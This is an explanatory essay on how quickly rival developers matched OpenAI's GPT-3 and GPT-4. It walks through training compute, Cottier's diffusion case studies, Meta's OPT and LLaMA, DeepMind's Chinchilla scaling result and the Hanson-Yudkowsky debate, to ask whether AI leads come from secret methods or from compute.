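# How quickly rival labs have matched frontier language models, and what that says about secret methods

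## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next in a passage, and by repeating that step it can answer questions, translate or write software. Frontier models are the most capable models released as of a given date, along with those close behind, and only a few companies train them.

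Between 2020 and 2024, the AI lab OpenAI introduced three models that each seemed well ahead of all others. It released GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then previewed o1, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, in September 2024. Other developers later achieved comparable results each time, in some cases within months, although OpenAI had disclosed its training methods in detail only for GPT-3.

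The question is why leads that looked so large did not last. Rivals may have known the methods all along and lacked only money and chips. Or they may have learned the methods from papers and departing staff, or found other methods that worked just as well. These explanations bear on a wider dispute about whether AI progress comes from a few insights that one developer can keep to itself, or from computing power and methods that the whole field largely shares.

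How quickly rivals catch up, and why, affects both safety testing and government policy. A company with a two-year lead can spend a year testing a dangerous system and still be first, which a company with a three-month lead cannot do. A government that wants to preserve a national lead would guard research secrets if the lead comes from secrets, and restrict chip sales if it comes from computing power. Forecasts of whether a single project could one day dominate all others also depend on how easily rivals can catch up.

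### How developers build a language model

The program first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design for these layers called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central operation is attention. For each token, the layer scores how relevant every earlier token is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to blend information from the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

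A model's parameters are the numbers that govern all these calculations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3 as a transformer with 175 billion parameters and 96 layers. GPT-3 represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers and can take in 2,048 tokens at once.

The parameters start out random. In the first and largest stage of training, pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and at each position predicts the next token. A measure called the loss records how badly it did:

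L = −(1/D) × Σ log p(token *t*, given the tokens before it)

Here D is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 0.01 would have a loss of about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes that change. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the text already contains the next token.

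The cost of this process is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which the field abbreviates as FLOP. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a language model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more operations, for a total of six. For GPT-3, 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10²³ operations, very close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10²³. Some later models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so N counts only that fraction.

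A pretrained model continues text, which does not always help the user, so developers train it further. They may fine-tune it, which means adjusting its parameters on a smaller set of example tasks or answers. They may also ask people which of two answers is better, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, to make the preferred kind more likely. Reasoning models such as o1 get more reinforcement learning, mainly on problems with checkable answers, to make chains of steps that end in a correct result more likely.

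The 2020 version of GPT-3 had none of this later training, which is part of why it impressed people. Brown and colleagues left its parameters unchanged and put a few worked examples, typically between 10 and 100, into the text it was to continue. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was the highest then reported for a model answering without reference documents, and it beat fine-tuned systems.

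### What outsiders already knew in 2020

Here, a recipe means everything needed to build a model except the machines: the architecture, the data preparation, the training objective and the settings. Much of GPT-3's recipe was public before GPT-3 existed. The transformer was three years old, and next-token prediction was older. OpenAI had also published an account of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in 2019. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's approach as similar to GPT-2's, "with relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training.

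Other companies had also been building larger models. The largest transformer language models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and, early in 2020, 17 billion. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft each built at least one of these models. Earlier work had also suggested that the loss falls smoothly as models grow, so a developer could have some confidence that a larger model would be better before paying for it. GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier model that uses all its parameters on every token. It required a large jump in spending, but it continued a trend that anyone in the field could see.

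The GPT-3 paper then gave the number of layers, the width, the batch size (how much text the model processes between corrections) and the learning rate (how large the corrections are) for eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI did not release the trained parameters, the training code or the finished dataset. A paper also conveys little of the practical knowledge needed to keep a long training run going across thousands of chips. So an outside team in mid-2020 had a good description of what to build, but still needed a lot of money and engineering work to build it.

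The later stages of training were less settled. Researchers had published early work on learning from human preferences, but the reinforcement learning behind o1 was still years away. What was public about GPT-3 in 2020 is therefore a poor guide to what was public about GPT-4 or o1 when they were released.

Secret sauce is the informal name for methods that only one developer knows and that give better results from the same compute. Suppose two laboratories each use 10²⁴ operations to train a model, and the second would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ to match the first one's result. The first laboratory's methods are then worth a factor of three, so its effective compute (the compute it used multiplied by the gain from better methods) is three times its rival's. That factor is secret sauce if no other laboratory has the methods. Once every laboratory has adopted them, it is shared algorithmic progress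 and no longer gives the first laboratory an advantage.

The same factor can be expressed as a delay. If the second laboratory quadruples its training compute every year, it makes up a threefold disadvantage in log 3 / log 4 ≈ 0.8 years, or between nine and ten months, without discovering anything. A laboratory can therefore have a real methodological secret and still be matched fairly quickly, if the secret is worth only a modest factor and the rival can keep buying chips.

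### Replication, matching and lag

Replication is a deliberate attempt to rebuild a specific model from its published description, while matching is reaching the same measured capability by any method, including the original one. People often say that one laboratory has "replicated" another's model when they mean only that its own model is about as good. A team can follow a description faithfully and still end up with a weaker model, or match a model whose design it has never seen. A successful replication is evidence that the published description was close to complete, whereas a match shows only that the original developer's method, secret or not, was not the only way to reach that capability in the time available.

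The lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability level and another reaching it. Every model has several dates, so the lag depends on which ones are compared. Suppose that two models, Alder and Birch, come from different companies and do equally well on every test.

| Event | Alder | Birch | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | January | November | 10 months |
| Announcement | July | December | 5 months |
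| Public release | October | January of the next year | 3 months |

Birch finished training ten months after Alder, but customers would have seen a gap of only three months between the releases. Alder's developer spent half a year on testing and further preparation before it announced anything, while Birch's developer hurried. Comparing dates across rows widens the range further. Twelve months passed between the end of Alder's training and Birch's release, but only one month between Alder's release and the end of Birch's training. Someone who believes that secrets last could cite the twelve months, and someone who believes the opposite could cite the one month, both using accurate dates.

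Which pair of dates to use depends on the question. The end of training is the natural choice for finding out who first knew how to do something, but companies seldom publish that date. Release dates are easy to find and show when the public could use each model, but they also depend on how long each company chose to wait. The four months from Alder's announcement in July to the end of Birch's training in November could measure how quickly a rival can respond, but not if Birch's developer was already at work in the spring and learned nothing from Alder.

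Measuring a lag also requires a rule for deciding when two models are equal. Analysts usually compare scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and different benchmarks can give different lags for the same two models.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected

The argument about hidden insights is older than any of these models. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) presents both sides through blog posts from 2008, a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011, and some later essays. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the volume. They disagreed about whether one AI project could improve so fast, and get so far ahead of everyone else, that it outgrew the rest of the world. They called that event "foom."

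Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights (page 406). He guessed that "about ten" of these insights were still missing (page 445). When Hanson objected that a machine would need many of them to outcompete the world, Yudkowsky replied that it seemed to need just "one or two" (page 450). He also thought the improvements an AI made to itself were "likely to stay local", because AI systems differed too much in design to trade them (page 281).

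Hanson thought that useful tools depend on "thousands of small insights" that build up across a large community of makers and users (page 10). He expected AI designs to converge, as those of most technologies do, and developers to share improvements built on common standards (pages 339 to 341). He argued that firms try to keep secrets but the secrets leak, so teams do not get very far ahead of one another (page 485).

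Any prediction about lags extends what Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote, since neither was forecasting the release schedules of language-model companies. Yudkowsky's view suggests that a developer with a decisive insight would take the lead and keep it. Even well-funded rivals would not catch up until they found the insight themselves, so the lag could be long or could grow. Hanson's view suggests short lags, several developers close together at any time, and models that resemble each other internally.

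Each of them also allowed for the other pattern. Yudkowsky expected the first successful AI to be a one-of-a-kind prototype, though it might draw on many published insights (page 458), which is compatible with close competition until the prototype works. Hanson granted that if only one insight mattered, a single team would be more likely to have it while the others did not (page 486). In his usual case, though, one team might have thirty insights that its rivals lack while they have thirty that it lacks, so its overall advantage could be small. Every laboratory would then have secret methods, but the lags between them would still be short.

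## Copying GPT-3, 2020–2022

A team trying to rebuild GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 could find the model's dimensions and much about its training text in OpenAI's paper. Brown and colleagues drew 60% of their training examples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 22% from pages they had collected by following links, 8% from each of two collections of books, and 3% from English Wikipedia. They had cut 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes, mainly by keeping pages that resembled better writing. They also used their preferred sources more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web text.

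Brown and colleagues gave little detail about other parts of the work. They named the book collections only as "Books1" and "Books2" and did not say where on the internet they came from. They wrote that they had split the model across Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster, dividing up both the layers and the calculations inside each layer. Without OpenAI's training code, anyone copying the model had to write their own software for this or wait for someone to release a substitute. Each training run was also expensive. When a bug left some benchmark questions in the training text, OpenAI did not train the model again because of the cost.

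The result itself probably helped rivals more than any of these details. As compute grew by another two orders of magnitude, the loss kept falling along the curve earlier researchers had found, with only small deviations. Brown and colleagues also cited evidence that, within a broad range, the number and width of the layers have little effect on the loss. A rival now had good reason to think that the spending would be worthwhile and that it did not have to get every setting right.

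### Two lags and the dates behind them

The fullest account of which labs followed GPT-3 is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 as a research fellow at Rethink Priorities. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3, and surveyed others more briefly. He used public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had experience with large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it learned by predicting the next piece of text, used all its parameters on every token, and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He found 13 such models up to September 2022, including GPT-3. The definition covers only design and compute, so a model could meet it and still be worse than GPT-3.

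Many of Cottier's numbers are best guesses, some with ranges spanning a factor of ten. He warns in the database behind the study that the data are incomplete and that the sources are not always the most reliable available.

He measured his two main lags from GPT-3's publication in May 2020. Seven months later DeepMind, a London lab owned by Google's parent company, finished training Gopher, which he considered clearly better than GPT-3. Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3. He judged it about as good as GPT-3, and outside researchers could obtain it.

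| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Access to the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Published May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | None; use through OpenAI's service |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Trained by December 2020, published December 2021 | 280 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | None |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | 9.3 × 10²² | Anyone |
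| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | At least 10²³ | None |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | About 3 × 10²³ | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | At least 10²³ | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | August 2022 | 130 billion | At least 10²³ | On request |

For PaLM, BLOOM and GLM-130B, the compute column gives only the threshold that a GPT-3-like model had to pass. The OPT-175B figure is calculated by applying the 6ND rule to the 300 billion tokens in Meta's planned learning-rate schedule.

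The seven months run from one model's publication to the end of another's training, which flatters DeepMind. OpenAI had also held its model back. Cottier's guess, in which he had little confidence, is that seven months passed between the end of GPT-3's training and the paper. Meta needed about four months for the same step with OPT-175B, and DeepMind took twelve with Gopher. Those intervals give three different lags for each rival:

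| Dates compared | Gopher | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's publication to the end of the rival's training | 7 months | About 19 months |
| Publication to publication | 19 months | 23 months |
| End of training to end of training | About 14 months | About 26 months |

Even the shortest count for Gopher does not measure how fast DeepMind could respond to GPT-3, because DeepMind was already scaling up language models when the GPT-3 paper came out. Geoffrey Irving, the Gopher paper's last-named author, told Cottier that this work began soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 then gave it "an organizational push". Cottier considered the seven-month catch-up unusually fast and unlikely to be repeated in other cases.

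### Few followers wanted an exact copy

Cottier distinguished two ways a developer could build a model like GPT-3. In a replication, the developer trains a new model from scratch with an identical architecture and gets within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. In what he called incremental research, which is one form of matching, the developer makes a relatively small change to an existing method and produces a comparable or better model.

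He found nine other GPT-3-like models between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, all of them incremental research. DeepMind and Google built larger models. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, changed how its model Jurassic-1-Jumbo splits text into tokens. The Korean company Naver and the Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu trained models for their own languages. None of these developers made their models' parameters widely available.

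He knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, by Meta and by EleutherAI, an independent research collective. One likely reason is that developers and researchers gain little from an exact copy. A developer about to spend millions of dollars would rather have a model that is better or serves a different market, and researchers find it easier to publish something new. The long wait for a replication is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 was hard to reproduce. By the time Meta published its copy, several companies had already trained models of the same size or larger, and a team that can do that can probably also train one using another lab's settings.

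None of these developers seems to have arrived at the idea independently, with the partial exception of DeepMind. Naver was the first to announce a comparable model, a year after the GPT-3 paper, and the others followed over the next twelve months. Such a project takes much less than a year, so most of the developers probably started after GPT-3 was public. Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's papers, anyone else would have taken another six months to discover either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling results behind it, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

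### Compute, then skilled staff, then publication choices

Rethink Priorities found that access to compute was the main obstacle for most would-be followers. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million), and that earlier experiments and failed attempts brought the total to about $49 million ($15 million to $130 million). The other inputs cost far less. He estimated salaries for an average project of this type at $1.7 million, about a sixteenth of the project's compute cost. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost around $660,000.

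Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3's release, every publicly known developer of a similar model was either a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital or a partnership that included one. Smaller groups got close only with computing power provided by others. BigScience, an open collaboration that the company Hugging Face helped to start, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with about €3 million of support from state research agencies. EleutherAI used chips provided free by CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company that wanted to test its hardware. To explain why GPT-2 had spread faster, Cottier pointed out that GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much compute to train and that OpenAI had not released even a small version of it.

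By the time Meta trained OPT-175B, the price had fallen steeply. Cottier estimated that the final run cost $1.7 million and the whole project $6 million, with a core team of 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Most of the saving came from the hardware. Meta's A100 chips rented for a similar price to the V100s OpenAI had used, according to Cottier, but can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second instead of 125 trillion. OpenAI reportedly got 21% of the theoretical speed out of its chips and Meta 47%, although laboratories may not all measure this percentage in the same way. On these figures, each of Meta's chips performed about 147 trillion useful operations per second, 5.6 times as many as the roughly 26 trillion for each of OpenAI's.

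Skill was the second obstacle, and it partly trades against money. Cottier modeled the budget for a replication as

B = Q × c × K × D / U

Here Q is the number of operations in the final run, and c is the list price of one operation on a rented chip at full speed. K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, so it rises with every failed attempt. D is the fraction of the list price that the team pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves. For a model with GPT-3's compute, on A100 chips at 2022 prices, Q × c is about $0.8 million. A leading laboratory that owns its chips might have K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, for a total of about $1 million. A small team that rents its chips and makes more mistakes might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, and would pay nearly $9 million for the same model.

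On this basis he thought that only the top three to seven laboratories could replicate GPT-3 for about $2 million, but that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could do it with $10 million. The model is crude, since chip utilization does not rise linearly with experience and a team may not find an employer willing to spend that much. Salaries also understate how hard staffing is. Researchers told him that universities in particular struggle to hire engineers who can keep one training run going across many machines.

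*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually frank description of that work at Meta, including problems for which the GPT-3 paper offered little preparation. At the reported speed, the team's 992 chips could have done the arithmetic in about 25 days, but the run stretched over two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times and swap out more than 100 machines, and the system restarted itself an estimated 70 or more additional times. The loss also repeatedly shot upward. Each time, the team went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate and tried again. At one point it replaced the optimizer, the procedure that computes the corrections to the parameters, but progress soon stalled and it changed back.

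Publication choices came third. All the developers in the case studies published their architecture and settings, which Cottier thought saved a replicator around 8% of the total compute. They held back training code and data more often. He estimated that the lack of public code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks, and that the lack of ready-made data delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. These are one person's best guesses with wide margins, but the delays are small compared with lags of around 20 months, so withheld code and data were not the main obstacle.

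A published discovery did more to lower the barrier than all of this. In March 2022 DeepMind reported, with its model Chinchilla, that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier used DeepMind's formula to calculate what GPT-3's loss would cost under the new advice:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI built it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
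| Same predicted loss, better balance | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05 × 10²³ |

The change cuts the compute needed to match GPT-3's loss by a factor of three, though an equal loss does not guarantee equal scores on every task. It came too late for Meta. EleutherAI had used 9.3 × 10²² operations to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which would have been nearly enough to match GPT-3 under the new advice. EleutherAI lacked the chips to do what OpenAI had done, but it also lacked a method that would have made most of those chips unnecessary, and OpenAI had not known that method in 2020 either.

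### The leading laboratories had the machines

A lack of compute cannot explain the delay at the richest companies. Google had the chips, engineers and data, but did not publish a model that clearly beat GPT-3 until PaLM in April 2022. Rethink Priorities concluded that before GPT-3, Google's own AI labs and DeepMind had not grasped how useful such models are and how predictably they improve with size. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that labs like Google's clearly had the resources to build an equivalent even before OpenAI did, but that she could not say whether it would have been a priority.

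OpenAI had an insight about where to spend money that its rivals lacked or did not trust. It published the evidence for part of that insight four months before GPT-3, in its study of how loss falls with scale, and revealed the rest when it published GPT-3.

Cottier estimated how far ahead of its time GPT-3 was. Based on the average growth of training compute in language models, a training run of that size would have been expected in June 2022, 25 months after the actual date. But the largest models often use about ten times the average compute, and allowing for that moved the expected date to July 2020, only two months after the actual date. A researcher at another laboratory gave him an offhand estimate of about a year. He weighted the three estimates at 30%, 50% and 20% respectively and got 11 months. The estimates differ so much that the average deserves little trust, but none of them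 suggests that the field would have needed many years to build a comparable model without OpenAI.

He thought the early arrival was most likely due to OpenAI's willingness to pay for the compute. In the terms of the 2008 debate, this insight mattered a great deal for a short time and then stopped being useful as a secret. Anyone could read the GPT-3 paper, and from July 2020 people with access to the model were posting demonstrations of it writing working software.

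### Whether OPT-175B was as good

Both headline lags depend on judging one model equal to or better than another. That judgment is fairly safe for Gopher but harder to make for OPT-175B. DeepMind reported that Gopher beat the best earlier results, from models including GPT-3, on 100 tasks, or 81% of those it compared.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to match GPT-3's size and performance, and they used the same number of layers and the same width. But their peak learning rate was twice OpenAI's, and they processed 2 million tokens between weight updates, where OpenAI had processed 3.2 million. The largest difference was in the training text. They didn't have OpenAI's dataset, so they combined existing public collections, including many Reddit conversations, into a corpus of about 180 billion tokens. The sources Brown and colleagues listed for GPT-3 total about 500 billion tokens.

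Meta's researchers tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks, using OpenAI's prompts. With no worked examples, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks. They report that it did worse on three, although they name only two. Results on three more were erratic for both families of models, probably because the test sets were tiny (one had 56 questions). On one other task, OPT-175B always beat GPT-3. When the prompts included one or more worked examples, the researchers describe the average scores as similar in the text, but write in a chart caption that OPT lags behind GPT-3.

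Some of the difference may come from the testing. On MultiRC, a reading test where OPT did badly, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran OpenAI's own model through its paid service. They excluded MultiRC from their averages, along with the one task that OPT always won. Cottier calculated that OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on the remaining 14 tasks. That was only just within his limit for a successful replication, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

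After the study appeared, readers reported that OPT-175B had a reputation among users for being much worse than GPT-3 in practice. A difference in training can explain part of this. By late 2022, OpenAI's service offered versions of GPT-3 that had been further trained to follow instructions, so users were comparing Meta's copy of a 2020 model with something newer. Zhang and colleagues themselves warned that OPT-175B handled direct instructions poorly and often got stuck repeating itself. But instruction training doesn't explain why some users also ranked OPT-175B below GPT-NeoX-20B, which had no such training and about a ninth of the parameters.

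Cottier accepted the criticism and replied that if he were starting again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. That would make his figure of 23 months a lower bound. The next candidate, GLM-130B, came about 26 months after GPT-3. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one, four and nine percentage points on three benchmarks they had chosen themselves. Cottier still thought it was probably the better model, but researchers had to apply for the parameters. He was 90% confident that in mid-November 2022, nearly 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, there was no indisputably better model that anyone could download immediately.

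If OPT-175B did fall short, the reason may have been its training data. Zhang and colleagues noted that Google's PaLM beat other models even after allowing for its size, and they suspected this was mainly because its training text was better and more varied. Another possible reason is that Meta's training run was unstable and its team had to improvise. These causes can't be separated, because nobody had the money to train the model twice and change only one thing.

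### How much of the lag was waiting

The 23 months may not be a good measure of how long Meta needed to copy GPT-3, because more than 16 of them had passed before its project began. Cottier estimated that Meta's team took 78 days to get from the start of the project to a trained model, compared with 92 days for OpenAI. Meta then spent four months on evaluation and writing before publishing in May 2022, which puts the start of the project in about October 2021.

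Some of that time helped Meta. The better chips became available, and in April 2021 researchers published a detailed guide to splitting very large models across thousands of processors. The guide came with free Nvidia software, Megatron-LM, which Meta used. But Meta had plenty of money, and Zhang and colleagues mention that in 2021 it had already released a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, of a type that uses only a fraction of them on each token. Meta could probably have started on a copy of GPT-3 sooner. More likely, it did not want one badly enough until 2021, when a copy had become much cheaper to make.

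Replicating GPT-3 was EleutherAI's founding goal, according to Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B. The group had already trained several smaller models, and it took its settings from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for its own, which saved perhaps a month. It stopped at 20 billion parameters because CoreWeave had a limited budget and chips were scarce. Black estimated a 40 to 50% chance that his team already had the skill to train a full-size copy and lacked only the compute. Cottier put the chance lower, though still above 20%, because a group that has never attempted a run of that size has not yet met the problems that come with it.

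## LLaMA and the models that matched GPT-4, 2023–2024

EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B one month before DeepMind published the Chinchilla result. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how many parameters and how much text a developer should use when the number of training operations is fixed. Under the 6ND rule, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens.

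Most developers had used their compute to make models larger. GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo and Gopher have between 175 billion and 280 billion parameters, yet each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. This was in line with OpenAI's 2020 study of how loss falls with scale, which recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by about the same factor, which is 3.2 for ten times the compute.

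### Spending the same compute on more text

They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance between model size and amount of text in three ways. The simplest was to fix a compute budget and train models of many sizes with it. A very small model has too few parameters to make good use of the text, and a very large one uses up the budget on too little text, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. They found this lowest point for nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, then extended the trend to larger budgets.

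Another of their methods fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect model would still have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. At the best balance, moving a little compute from parameters to text no longer changes the loss, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combined with C = 6ND, this means N should grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of the compute. The fitted exponents were 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, and the other two methods gave values even closer to 0.5. OpenAI's study had implied 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens.

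Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Developers lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and a model reaches its best loss when that decline ends at the same time as training. OpenAI's researchers had used the same schedule for every model, so they judged training on less text by losses measured partway through the schedule, while the learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than a properly scheduled short run would have reached. The models they tested were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, many with under 100 million parameters. The leading laboratory had published a serious mistake, and much of the field followed it for two years until a rival published the correction.

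To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also passed 63.4% more than a year before June 2023, when a group of competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach that score. The comparison with Gopher is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and different proportions of the same data sources. There were also only these two large runs to compare. But the improvement was large and took no extra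 training compute, which persuaded other developers to train on much more text.

The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who also has to pay to run the finished model has a reason to make it smaller and train it longer.

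### LLaMA used less compute than GPT-3 and only public data

Meta did exactly that in February 2023. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, described four models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. The second-smallest, LLaMA-13B, trained on 1 trillion tokens:

6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion = 7.8 × 10²² operations

Training LLaMA-13B took a quarter of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with about 25 billion parameters trained on 510 billion tokens would have the lowest loss for this budget. Meta instead used about half the parameters and twice the text, so the model needed less computation to run. At two operations per parameter, LLaMA-13B needs 26 billion operations to process a token, compared with 350 billion for GPT-3. LLaMA-13B could also run on a single V100 chip.

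The design was close to the one that Cottier, using DeepMind's formula, had expected to reproduce GPT-3's loss. The benchmark scores suggest that the formula was about right, or even a little pessimistic:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 (175 billion) | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.9 | 79.2 |
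| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| ARC, easy science questions | 68.8 | 74.8 |
| ARC, hard science questions | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 |
| RACE, high-school reading | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| MMLU | 43.9 | 46.9 |

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on seven of these nine tests, though several of the margins are small. Touvron and colleagues took GPT-3's scores from earlier papers instead of retesting it under their own conditions, so a difference of a point or less means little. The gain on BoolQ is large enough that test conditions are unlikely to explain it. The results suggest that LLaMA-13B was at least about as good as the 2020 version of GPT-3, which no one could say with confidence of OPT-175B. LLaMA-13B came out 33 months after the GPT-3 paper.

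By then many more organizations could obtain the compute needed for that capability. Touvron and colleagues reported that LLaMA-13B took 135,168 chip-hours, about a sixth of the 809,472 they gave for OPT-175B, which Meta had trained on the same type of chip. On the 2,048 chips available to the LLaMA team, training LLaMA-13B would take less than three days. Experiments and other development work used more energy than the final runs, however. The researchers estimated that the whole project used 2,638 megawatt-hours, about 3.4 times the 777 or so used to train the four LLaMA models. That is within the range of two to five that Cottier had assumed for a project's total compute relative to its final run.

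Touvron and colleagues credited GPT-3 for normalizing the numbers before each part of a layer, Google's PaLM for a function used inside the layers, and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo family for the method of tracking word order. All the training text came from public sources. English web pages from Common Crawl made up 67% of the mix, and another cleaned selection of web pages made up 15%. The rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A competent team could therefore match GPT-3 without access to OpenAI's dataset or any unpublished architecture.

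Public data may have held back the largest model, LLaMA-65B, on tests of knowledge. It used about as much compute as Chinchilla and beat it on all five common-sense tests with published scores for both models, but scored 63.4% on MMLU, a knowledge test, compared with Chinchilla's 67.5%. Touvron and colleagues suggested that having fewer books might explain the difference. They had used 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, whereas the developers of Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM had used up to two terabytes of books. If they were right, a private collection of text gave a limited advantage of a few points on MMLU.

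Meta initially gave LLaMA's weights, the trained parameters, only to approved researchers. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, describes the license as limited to research. In early March 2023 someone posted the files online as a torrent. People without Meta's approval could then run the models on their own machines and fine-tune them. Some used answers from OpenAI's models for the fine-tuning, as Stanford's Alpaca team did.

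### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its score on MMLU as 86.4%. The best earlier language model from another developer had scored 70.7% under similar conditions, and models tuned for the benchmark had reached 75.2%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 solved 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, and 26.2% for PaLM. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

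OpenAI had described GPT-3 in detail, but it gave only a broad outline of GPT-4. The model is a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, and the details of its data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

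A rival could still learn something from the report. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI's researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. They fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. Their chart sets GPT-4's compute equal to one, so it does not reveal how much they used, but it does show that loss was still falling predictably at that scale. This is one of the things a developer would most want to know before paying for a run that large.

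OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the reinforcement learning. Its exam results therefore came mostly from pretraining, the stage for which outsiders had the best public instructions. Rivals did not have to discover an unknown kind of training to match those results, though they still needed to learn the later training for other purposes, such as making the model follow requests.

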